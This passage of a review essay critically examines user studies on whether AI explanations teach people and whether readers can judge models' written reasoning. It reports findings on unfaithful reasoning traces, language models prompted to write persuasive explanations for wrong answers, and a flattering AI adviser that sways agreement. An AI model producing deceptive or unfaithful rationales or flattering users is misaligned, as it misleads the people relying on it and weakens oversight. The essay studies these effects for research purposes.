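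Difficulty probably matters too. In the sequence study, which varied difficulty within a single experiment, explanations helped much less when the task was harder. Lai and colleagues suspect that spotting fake reviews is too hard to learn from a short tutorial, and the bee researchers deliberately chose three species that are easy to confuse. But the studies differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible. An experiment could test one of these differences by giving two groups the same bee photographs and explanations but telling only one group the right answers.

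These experiments provide little evidence about how long people remember what they learn. In the bee and building studies, the final test came immediately after the help ended, and the whole building study took about 15 minutes. When Chiaburu and colleagues report no "lasting" learning, they mean that having seen the explanations did not help people a few minutes later.

### Explanations that come and go

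Someone who uses a model regularly may have explanations for some cases and not for others. *Incremental XAI* imitates this by testing people with and without an explanation on every trial. For each of 30 houses, its 160 participants predicted the price an AI would give, first without an explanation and then with one. They then saw the AI's actual price.

The explanations were simple formulas that approximated the AI. One might add $17,000 for each bathroom, for instance, and further amounts for living area, age and quality. The researchers compared four kinds, each with a different group:

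- A global explanation used one formula for every house.
- A local explanation used a new formula for each house, based on similar houses.
- A "subglobal" explanation had one formula for ordinary houses and another for large ones.
- An incremental explanation also treated large houses separately, but presented their formula as a few changes to the ordinary one.

The local formulas were the most faithful. On average they came within about $32,000 of the AI's price, compared with about $50,000 for the subglobal and incremental kinds and $68,000 for the global formula. While people could see the explanations, the local ones worked as well as the subglobal and incremental ones. The average error across these three groups was $66,000, compared with $145,000 for the global formula.

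The results changed when people had to predict the price of a large house before seeing the explanation. People who had studied local explanations were off by about $105,000 more than people who had studied subglobal or incremental ones. A local formula is accurate for one house, but its numbers change for the next, so readers learn little they can reuse. Although local explanations were the most faithful and among the most helpful when visible, they were among the worst for teaching people to predict prices without them, at least for unusual houses.

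When the explanation was shown, a participant could also do well just by copying the formula's price from the screen. If the houses in the study were typical of the data, copying would have given an average error of about $54,000 for the three better kinds of explanation, less than the participants' own average of $66,000.

Everyone saw the AI's real price 30 times and could have learned from that alone, and every group had some kind of explanation. Differences between the groups' scores without explanations must come from the kind of explanation they had, but the study can't show how much any kind taught people beyond what the feedback did.

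The screening also left out many beginners. After a tutorial on the formulas, recruits had to answer questions about how to use them, and 336 of 496 failed. The 160 who took part were already fairly skilled readers. They rated the four kinds of explanation about equally helpful, despite the large differences in their accuracy.

### Beliefs that spread to other decisions

People may retain a belief about the world from an explanation, and that belief may be wrong. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied how explanations affect mental models, the internal pictures people use to predict what will happen. In one experiment, 607 laypeople played investment games, in which a player decides whether to trust someone else with money. In the other, 153 real-estate experts estimated the listing prices of German apartments. Participants worked alone, with an AI's predictions, or with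 predictions and a breakdown of how much each feature contributed to them.

The researchers tracked people's decisions and their beliefs about the features, such as how much a balcony adds to an apartment's price. Explanations changed how people weighed the information in front of them and had a more lasting effect on their beliefs. Predictions alone don't allow people to revise their beliefs in the same way, because people can compare their answer with the AI's but can't see where their reasoning differs.

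Bauer and colleagues found confirmation bias: people more readily accepted information that fit what they already believed. Misconceptions can therefore survive or even grow stronger with repeated explanations. Two loan officers who read the same rationales for two months could end up with different beliefs about borrowers, and the average of their scores would not show the difference.

The changes also affected decisions in related areas. To illustrate the risk, Bauer and colleagues imagine a loan officer whose AI relies heavily on how applicants charge their smartphones. He comes to see charging habits as a sign of character and judges his daughter's new boyfriend by them. The explanation may accurately describe how the AI predicts loan repayment, but it doesn't cover other judgments about people.

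### What people still know after withdrawal

When people's scores don't drop after the explanations are removed, they have retained something, but it may be knowledge of the model, knowledge of the task, or a memorized cue. For example, a person might know that the model gives the word "Chicago" a lot of weight, know that people who invent a hotel stay tend to mention the city's name, or have just memorized that "Chicago" means fake. On the reviews that Lai and colleagues used, all three would often lead her to the same answer.

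To separate them, researchers could instead pick genuine reviews that the model wrongly calls fake because they mention Chicago, and ask people both what the model would say and whether the review is real. Someone who understood the model and the task would say that the model would answer "fake" but the review is genuine, while someone who had only memorized the word would probably think the review was fake. With reviews of New York hotels, a person who knew why the cue works would look for "New York" instead.

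In *Designing Algorithmic Advice for Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri analyze people's choices with inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers the goals that would explain a series of decisions. They propose it as a way to distinguish people who comply with an algorithm's advice only temporarily from people who have adopted its approach. Two people with equal scores could differ in this respect.

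Taking explanations away can't show whether people have become better at reading them. A loan officer who reads rationales expertly and one who has never looked at them could do equally well once the rationales are gone. To measure reader skill, researchers have to leave the explanations in place and compare trained readers with untrained ones, as Lai and colleagues did, or bring the explanations back with a model that neither group has seen.

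## What readers take from a model's written reasoning

Anyone who can read can follow a model's written rationale, whereas people have to learn what the colors on a heatmap mean. But readers bring habits formed by reading human writing. When a colleague explains her reasons step by step, the steps are usually related to how she reached her conclusion. A language model's steps may not be, and readers can't easily tell from the text whether they are.

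### How a rationale can convince without being faithful

Training is part of the reason. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, point out that the published training methods for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, mainly reward correct final answers and don't check whether the written steps lead to them. Developers also train models on human preferences, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, note that people prefer wordy responses. Neither kind of training directly rewards an accurate account of what produced the answer.

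Puduppully and colleagues trained small language models on made-up arithmetic problems to see how far a model's written steps can diverge from its answer. One problem asks how many organs are in a salt marsh, given facts about its manatees and their organs. A program generated the problems, so it could check every step of a model's solution, including whether the step used the right quantities. They trained the main model only on correct solutions.

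On problems like those in training, right answers almost always came with valid solutions. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps, the model got 58% right, and 31.6% of those right answers followed an invalid solution. More than half of the invalid solutions contained no error of form or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. In the salt marsh problem, a step might add the number of manatees where it should add the number of salivary glands. Both numbers are 21, so the sum is still correct, and a reader who checked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

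Such coincidences are more common here than in ordinary arithmetic, because the problems use only the numbers from 0 to 22. But the researchers also trained models on solutions copied from unrelated problems. These models answered 82% of problems of the trained length correctly, even though every solution they wrote was about a different problem. They did well mostly on short problems. On problems longer than those they had trained on, they did about as well as a program that always answers zero. Text about another problem's quantities can hardly describe how a model solved this one, though no reader would find it convincing either.

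Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, give an example of convincing text that there was no reason to consider faithful. They showed people answers from the model DeepSeek R1. One group also saw R1's own step-by-step reasoning, while another saw an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. In 83% of cases, people said the argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning.

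R1's reasoning also did badly in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025). Four groups of 25 people each rated one kind of rationale on a five-point scale. R1's reasoning scored lowest on whether people could follow each step without confusion, at 3.46, while short, correct rationales assembled by a program scored 4.84. Yet three of the four smaller models in the study did best when trained on R1's reasoning.

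### The dispute over measuring faithfulness

Puduppully and colleagues measured validity, or whether the steps form a correct derivation of the answer, and they state that they did not measure faithfulness. A solution might be valid yet have played no part in producing the answer, or be invalid because it faithfully records a mistake that happened not to affect the answer.

Some tests of faithfulness alter the rationale and check whether the answer changes. Others look for influences on the answer that the rationale omits. Hong and Roth follow earlier work in treating forward and counterfactual simulation as a special case of measuring faithfulness, in which a rationale is faithful to the extent that a reader can use it to predict the model. Skeptics doubt that such tests measure faithfulness at all, among them Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva in their May 2026 paper, *Faithfulness metrics don't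 measure faithfulness*.

The dispute limits what researchers can conclude from user studies. They can look up whether an answer is right, so they can test whether a cue such as length correlates with right answers, but usually not whether it correlates with faithful rationales.

### Which step mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a narrower ability: whether readers can tell which earlier sentences in a model's written reasoning influenced a later one. Readers who understand how the model used its reasoning should at least be able to do this.

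To find out which sentences affected a later one, Levy and colleagues took reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 grade-school math problems. They deleted one sentence and had the model write the later target sentence again. They removed all randomness from the model's output, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another language model then rated how similar the old and new target sentences were. The researchers kept only the clear cases, in which the target sentence had changed almost completely or hardly at all.

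Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Only one of the four changed the target when deleted. Participants also saw how the changed sentence would begin, as a hint.

In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model starts working out something else. An obvious but wrong choice is the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint.

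The 80 participants had university degrees and spoke English as their first language. Each answered 50 questions, with a bonus for the best scorers. They averaged 29.0%, compared with 25% for guessing, and scores ranged from 12% to 48%.

Participants were not simply guessing, however. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is about five standard errors *below* chance. To do worse than chance, people must have been drawn to the wrong sentences. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right on only 40% of those questions, or 10 out of 25. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.)

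Experience with AI made no measurable difference. The 68 people who said they were familiar with this kind of reasoning text scored 29%, and the other 12 scored 30%. A group of 12 is too small to rule out a modest benefit from familiarity, but people who used AI tools more often did no better. People who took longer over a question did no better either.

Participants' accuracy trended slightly upward over the 50 questions, but the change wasn't significant (*p* = 0.089). They got faster, from about 81 seconds a question to about 43. Levy and colleagues don't describe telling participants which answers were right, so participants had little to learn from.

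The deletion test may make these scores look worse than they should, because deleting one of two copies of the same information changes nothing, even if the model used both. The length of James's sprints is in the problem itself, so the model could still use it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeats it. A participant who chose that sentence had a reasonable idea of where the number came from, but the test counted that choice as an error. The test also measures only the effect on the next sentence, and the final answer might have been the same either way.

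Even so, the below-chance score on Qwen's reasoning is hard to dismiss. Participants knew to look for a sentence whose removal would change the next one, and they had a hint about the change. People reading a rationale in ordinary use have neither the instruction nor the hint. Even with this help, participants tended to look for logical connections when the correct answer was a filler phrase.

### Cues that readers go by

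Readers who can't tell which steps mattered still have to decide whether to believe the answer. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to look for errors in an example. Some first judged whether the model's plan was reasonable, and others went to the key assumptions or results. One looked for places where the model repeated itself, taking this as a sign that it was struggling.

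Repetition is a surface cue that might accompany errors and might even be a faithful sign of difficulty, but the survey was meant to guide the design of a tool and didn't test either idea. Several participants also complained that the reasoning was long and repetitive in general. If so, repetition would be a poor way to identify the bad parts.

Longer explanations can impress readers more. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favored longer, more detailed explanations. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which people overestimated a language model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations.

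In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw R1's full reasoning accepted 64.5% of its answers, while people who saw a short summary accepted 58.5%. Most of the difference came from correct answers. However, the six-point gap could easily be chance, and the two texts differed in style as well as length. There is no good evidence here that length is associated with correctness or faithfulness. Long reasoning can also put people off, as R1's did in the ratings Bhambri and colleagues collected.

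Kim and colleagues tested two other cues, sources and inconsistencies, on a larger scale. They had 308 people answer eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Nobody received feedback. The last column of the table gives the participants' own accuracy, averaged over the questions that Theta got right and wrong.

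| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right (%) | Agreed when Theta was wrong (%) | Own accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more whether Theta was right or wrong. In this experiment, having an explanation couldn't be a sign that an answer was correct, because right and wrong answers had explanations equally often. It couldn't be a sign of faithfulness either, because the researchers got the explanations by telling a model which answer to defend.

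Sources also came equally often with right and wrong answers, so their presence was just as uninformative. Many people treated it as a signal anyway, and 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources. The sources' content was more useful because it was real and mostly accurate, so it could contradict a wrong answer. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that difference may arise because more careful people are more likely to click. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source.

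A source can therefore help a reader check whether an answer is correct. It doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer.

### When an inconsistency is a useful warning

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, compared with none of the 12 for right answers. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

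In this set, an inconsistency always meant that the answer was wrong. A reader who rejected the three inconsistent explanations and accepted the other 21 would have judged 15 of the 24 correctly, compared with 12 for a reader who accepted everything. Rejecting inconsistent explanations is the same kind of rule as the loan officer's rule about hedging, and it has the same weakness, because 9 of the 21 consistent explanations were for wrong answers.

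Participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation was inconsistent (69.7% of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3%). But they still usually accepted answers that the explanation contradicted, even though Kim and colleagues thought most people would be able to notice the contradictions.

The evidence comes from only three questions, and the researchers didn't add or remove inconsistencies, so people may have disagreed with those answers for other reasons. The model had also been told to defend the wrong answers, which may produce more contradictions than its own mistakes would.

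An inconsistency may also be evidence of unfaithfulness. If the population figures had determined Theta's answer, it should have been no. A reader can reasonably suspect that the answer came from something other than the figures, although a model could also have used them and reasoned badly.

In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people were free to ask ChatGPT questions, and one of them made use of such a warning. This participant wanted to know whether Tesla had shown its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first gave the year of the car as 2008 and later as 2006. The participant noticed the discrepancy, checked the individual facts over three more rounds of questions, and got the right answer.

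### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

An explanation can also do harm by making a wrong answer more believable. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Their 589 participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then change their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw reasons for it written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Some of the verdicts were wrong, and their reasons argued for the wrong conclusion.

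Wrong verdicts misled people even without reasons. Adding reasons to those verdicts increased belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and reduced belief in true ones by a further 0.72 points.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, as measured by how much people changed their ratings after reading them. That comparison is less convincing, because someone who already believes a true headline can raise their rating only a little when an honest explanation confirms it, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive one denies it.

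Logical flaws gave readers some protection against false headlines, which they believed 0.35 points less when the reasons, even if true, would not have supported the verdict. For true headlines the estimate was −0.31 points, which was not significant, and a lower rating would mean that flawed reasons had misled people more. So it isn't clear that readers were spotting the flaws. The researchers had also roughly balanced sound and flawed logic across honest and deceptive explanations, so in this experiment logic was not a cue to whether the verdict was right.

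When people read deceptive reasons for a false headline, those who considered themselves knowledgeable about the headline believed it slightly more than others did.

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation that people now see alongside a model's answers. They gave difficult physics, chemistry and math problems to 125 high-school graduates, who had enough background to follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. They defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

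| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Correct judgments (%) | False trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 47.3 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 43.6 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 40.9 |

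In the paper's figures, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer, yet the paper says that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. It also says that these explanations made people accept answers whether or not the answers were right. The one-sided arguments did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones.

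Arguments for and against were the only kind of explanation that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones by a similar amount, and the paper recommends them. But each group had only 25 people and made about 200 judgments in total, so the 6.6-point advantage in accuracy over showing only the answer is about 1.3 standard errors. The data can't establish that any of the explanations helped, or that one was better than another.

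In the experiment, readers accepted R1's answer 86.7% of the time when they found its full reasoning helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. The published figures imply that R1 was wrong in about 45% of the cases readers found helpful and about 56% of those they didn't. Readers therefore treated their feeling of being helped as a strong sign that the answer was right, though it was at best a weak one.

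### Finding a mistake in the text

Those participants couldn't easily check what they read. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, used easier material and found that people can be good at checking. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 present its reasoning in six formats, including plain step-by-step text, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. The texts averaged about four steps. The researchers put a single error into some of them, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, and asked 50 people to find it.

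People picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step text, but only 57.1% of the time when the text began with a plan. Yet 26% of participants preferred the format with a plan, and 22% preferred plain text. People also seemed to see more errors that weren't there when the text had a plan (in 19.2% of sound texts, against 7.7% for plain text). Each format had at most 50 judgments, divided between sound and faulty texts, so those percentages probably represent about five false alarms with a plan and two without.

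The same participants disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Together with the results from Levy and colleagues, this suggests that readers can often tell whether a step is true but have much more trouble telling what it was for.

Checking the steps is still a sensible way to judge an answer as long as faulty steps tend to accompany wrong answers, as they usually do on familiar problems. On the hardest problems that Puduppully and colleagues used, a reader who rejected every answer with an invalid solution would have rejected nearly a third of the right ones. Lim and colleagues inserted errors that were designed to be easy to locate, so nobody had to notice that a step with perfect arithmetic was about the wrong quantity.

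### Predicting a model from an unfaithful rationale

Hong and Roth argue that a rationale can help readers predict what a model will do even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. In their study, described earlier, GPT-4's rationales made people only slightly more accurate at predicting its answers, but accuracy rose on five of the seven kinds of follow-up question, stayed the same on one and fell on one.

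The participants' notes suggest how an unfaithful rationale could help readers predict a model's answers. One rationale mentioned programs that give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. A participant took this to mean that few students are guaranteed a lunch, and used it to predict the model's answer to a related question. This works as long as the model applies the same criterion again, even if that criterion didn't produce the first answer.

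This kind of prediction fails when the new question changes something the rationale doesn't cover. One rationale said that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up question changed a condition, and the participant couldn't tell whether the model would still say yes. On questions that reversed an assumption in the original, participants scored 36% without the rationales and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Many participants predicted that the model would repeat its first answer. This worked well when the new question was nearly the same as the old one, but the rationales did little to help them recognize when it wouldn't.

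## Repeated exposure to persuasive rationales

In several of those experiments, readers never found out which rationales had misled them, so they had little chance to improve. With practice, people might become better at judging what a model writes, or their trust in it might rise or fall without their judgment improving.

A change in reliance alone can't show which of these has happened. Suppose the bank's model is right on 80 of 100 applications, and the loan officer at first accepts 90 of its recommendations, 72 right and 18 wrong. Later she accepts only 70. If 56 of those are right and 14 are wrong, she has become more suspicious of all the recommendations, and she now judges 62 of the 100 correctly instead of 74. If 68 are right and 2 are wrong, she has learned to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and she judges 86 correctly.

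### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how reliance changes over five conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence. One question was whether a helium balloon in a car moves forwards or backwards when the car accelerates. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

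The adviser was usually a language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, so its arguments weren't accounts of how it had reached that answer. In the first four conversations, it was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, which was the test, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

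Participants learned the right answer after each conversation in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2. Experiment 3 randomly assigned people to get this feedback or not, and gave some of them only a hint, a single message that stated an answer without arguing for it. In Experiment 4, everyone got feedback, and some people talked to another participant instead of a model.

The test question also varied. In the first two experiments, participants were unsure of the answer, and the adviser was right about half the time. In Experiment 3, it was the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. In Experiment 4, participants were again confident, but the adviser was right about half the time.

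The table shows the percentage of people who followed the adviser in the final conversation, according to its record in the first four.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | Model | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | Model | Yes | 67 | | 21 |
| 3 | Model | No | 38 | | 48 |
| 3 | Hint | Yes | 25 | | 6 |
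| 3 | Hint | No | 19 | | 16 |
| 4 | Model | Yes | 90 | 55 | |
| 4 | Person | Yes | 51 | 45 | |

The figures in the paper's abstract, 67% and 21% with feedback and 38% and 48% without it, come from the model's conversations in Experiment 3. The difference between 38% and 48% is not significant, so there is no good evidence that people without feedback distinguished between the two advisers or preferred the worse one.

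Everyone who followed the adviser in that final conversation gave up a correct answer, which they had held with 95% confidence on average. Feedback helped people resist an adviser that had always been wrong, but it made them easier to mislead when the adviser had always been right. In the latter case, 67% of people with feedback followed the adviser, compared with 38% of those without it.

An adviser that is always wrong about questions with two answers is as useful as one that is always right, because the reader can pick the other answer. Participants in Experiment 1 didn't take full advantage of this. After the adviser gave four wrong answers in a row, with feedback each time, 61% still followed it on a question they were unsure about. The same group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

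### How reliance changed along the way

The next table shows how often people who received feedback followed the adviser in the first and fourth conversations, counting only conversations where the adviser disagreed with them.

| Experiment and group | First (%) | Fourth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: model, always right | 80 | 95 |
| 1: model, right half the time | 77 | 54 |
| 1: model, never right | 56 | 35 |
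| 3: model, always right | 74 | 90 |
| 3: model, never right | 61 | 42 |
| 3: hint, always right | 32 | 28 |
| 3: hint, never right | 29 | 4 |

The directions are as expected, but the individual figures are imprecise. In Experiment 1, each figure comes from about 20 people, because the adviser disagreed in only half of the conversations. In Experiment 3, only the fall for never-right hints was significant. The fourth and fifth conversations in Experiment 1 also can't be compared directly. Reliance on the never-right adviser rose from 35% to 61% between them, probably because people were much less sure of their answer to the final question.

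Without feedback, reliance did not change systematically in Experiment 2. In Experiment 3, reliance on the always-right model rose from 65% to 100% even without feedback, but the 100% figure comes from only 18 people. Reliance dropped to 38% in the final conversation, when the model argued for a wrong answer.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. In Experiment 4, reliance on the always-right model rose from 83% to 90%, which was not a significant increase, but it had little room to rise. Reliance had more room to rise on the final question in Experiment 3 because people were very sure of their own answers. On that question, feedback on a good record raised reliance by 29 points, about as much as feedback on a bad record lowered it (27 points). People can apparently gain trust too, at least when they are reluctant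 to give up their own answer.

### The source or its arguments

The hints in Experiment 3 contained no arguments, so readers could learn from them only how often the source was right. If people in the conversations had also become better at judging arguments, one might expect the adviser's record to matter more in the conversations than with the hints. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference, which fits the view that people had learned how reliable the source was rather than how to judge its arguments.

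That result depends on the scale. The researchers compared the odds of following the adviser, which are the number of people who followed it divided by the number who didn't. These odds were about eight times higher for the always-right adviser than for the never-right one in conversations, and about five times higher with hints. The share of people who followed the adviser differed by 46 percentage points in conversations but only 19 with hints. The adviser's record also changed how far people's confidence shifted toward its answer, by 37 points in conversations and 18 with hints, a difference that was just significant (*p* = 0.049).

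Even on the odds scale, the comparison is too imprecise to show that the effects were equal. The data are compatible with the record having anywhere from a third to eight times as much effect in conversations as with hints.

Experiment 4 is harder to reconcile with the idea that people only tally right and wrong answers. A perfect record made people much more likely to follow a model but only slightly more likely to follow a human adviser. They followed always-right models 90% of the time and half-right models 55%, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers.

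Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. The researchers hadn't told participants which kind of adviser they had, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. These participants were about as likely to follow the adviser as the rest, which counts somewhat against the suggestion.

The other suggestion is that the human advisers explained themselves badly. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's, and 35% of the conversations in which they argued for right answers contained false statements, compared with about 5% of the model's. One told a participant that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall." If poor explanations cancelled out a good record, participants must have paid some attention to what the advisers wrote.

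Other evidence also suggests that they did. In first conversations, before the model had any track record, people followed it 82% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 60% when it argued for the wrong one. When the model gave only a bare hint, people were no more likely to follow it if it was right. The gap depended on how confident people were in their original answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that it was about 17 points for people who were 90% confident, but only about one point for people who were 50% confident. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' theorem that people need their own intuitions to catch a model's errors.

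Part of the gap arose because the model sometimes conceded. Across the experiments, it did so in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a wrong answer and almost never otherwise. When these concessions were excluded, the advantage for right answers was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Whether people read better with practice

If practice made people better judges of arguments, the gap between how often they follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong should widen over the five conversations. By the final conversations of Experiment 4, people had received feedback four times and were about as confident as people in the first conversations of all the experiments. They followed the model 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. This 15-point gap is no wider than the 22-point gap in first conversations, although Experiment 4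 used a newer model, which may have argued better.

Only Experiment 3 showed any sign of improvement. Among people who talked to the model without feedback, the gap was only 6 points in the first conversation and grew significantly over the next three. But it did not grow in Experiment 2, which also had no feedback. Much of the growth probably comes from the always-right adviser's unusual 100% in the fourth conversation, a figure based on 18 people.

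The adviser that was right half the time provides a cleaner test, because its record gives no guidance and readers have to judge each argument. After four conversations with this adviser in Experiment 1, about 87% of people followed it when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. This group had only 44 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But when measured by how far people's confidence shifted, right answers had a significantly greater advantage here than in the never-right group. Perhaps people examine arguments more closely when they can't simply trust or distrust the source. Jones and colleagues advise caution, because right answers had no advantage in the experiment as a whole.

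When the model argued for a wrong answer, it used mathematics and general principles less often, and it more often acknowledged the participant's point before disagreeing. Practiced readers could have learned to use these differences as surface cues. People were also more likely to agree with a model that flattered them, even though flattery did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers did not vary flattery, so it may not have caused the agreement.

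People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more of the original questions correctly, but they weren't measurably harder to persuade. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

The strongest evidence that people had learned about the source is still the final conversation in Experiment 3, in which the model argued for a false answer to a question participants knew well. Two thirds of those whose model had always been right before gave up their correct answer, even though four rounds of feedback had given them a chance to learn how it argued. If they had become good judges of its arguments, they should have resisted a false one whatever the model's record.

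### Noticing errors without acting on them

People without feedback sometimes suspected that their adviser was wrong. In Experiment 2, participants rated how often their adviser had said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.0 for the always-right adviser and 4.0 for the never-right one. In the first four conversations, they also followed the never-right adviser less often, 53% of the time compared with 83% for the always-right one. But in the final conversation they followed the two equally often.

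Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, people may notice problems with advice even when their reliance on it stays flat.

Those who had feedback knew that the never-right adviser was unreliable, but not why. In Experiment 1, they thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers (5.9).

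These results come from single sessions, and conversations in Experiment 1 averaged little more than a minute. Most participants were students, and the researchers did not pay anyone for correct answers. Longer practice or higher stakes might produce better readers.

### Forty explanations, most of them misleading

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave people more practice. Their 205 participants each saw 40 exam questions in random order, each with an AI's answer and an explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Ten answers were right and had sound explanations, and 30 were wrong and had misleading ones. Fan and colleagues describe no feedback during the task.

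Average trust fell from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants, trust fell by 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the whole session. This decline was statistically significant, but tiredness could also lower ratings over a 45-minute survey. Whether the previous explanation had been sound or misleading made almost no difference to trust in the next one.

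The paper reports much larger changes after runs of similar explanations. Average trust in the next item was 4.1 after participants had detected one misleading explanation, and about 2.0 after they had detected ten in a row. After runs of sound explanations, trust recovered from 4.2 to more than 5.8. Fan and colleagues conclude that repeated detection erodes trust and that sound explanations restore it.

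The definition of a run undermines this conclusion. A misleading explanation counts as detected if the participant gave it a trust rating of 1 to 3. Almost anyone might give one low rating, but only very distrustful people give ten in a row, and they will probably rate the next item low too. Average trust would therefore fall as runs got longer even if nobody's trust changed.

The recovery has a similar problem. When 40 explanations, ten of them sound, are shuffled, all ten sound ones appear in a row in only about one in 27 million orders. The long runs were probably explanations that participants had rated highly, whether or not they were sound. If so, the rising curve comes from comparing trusting people with less trusting ones. To separate these effects, researchers could assign people to runs of sound or misleading explanations and follow each person's ratings.

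The study provides better evidence about where people's ability to detect wrong answers comes from. Participants said what they based each trust rating on. When they relied on the explanation, as they did about 65% of the time, they trusted wrong answers almost as much (4.53) as right ones (4.59). The gap was larger when they relied on what they already knew, with ratings of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Fan and colleagues don't report whether either difference grew over the 40 questions, so it is unclear whether readers improved.

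Participants also rated their general trust in AI before and after the survey. Most didn't change their rating. About 10% went from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11% went the other way.

### First impressions

The order in which people see a model's errors may also affect what they learn. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, had 110 students use an AI tool to search 30 cooking videos and check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four of the rules involved things the tool recognized well, and four involved things it recognized badly. Half the students began with the tool's strengths and half with its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, which marked the relevant parts of a video and showed how confident the tool was about what it had detected.

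Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognized the things it was good at. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in each outcome.

Explanations did not remove either effect. They made students more confident in predicting the tool's output, but not more accurate. Students were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing.

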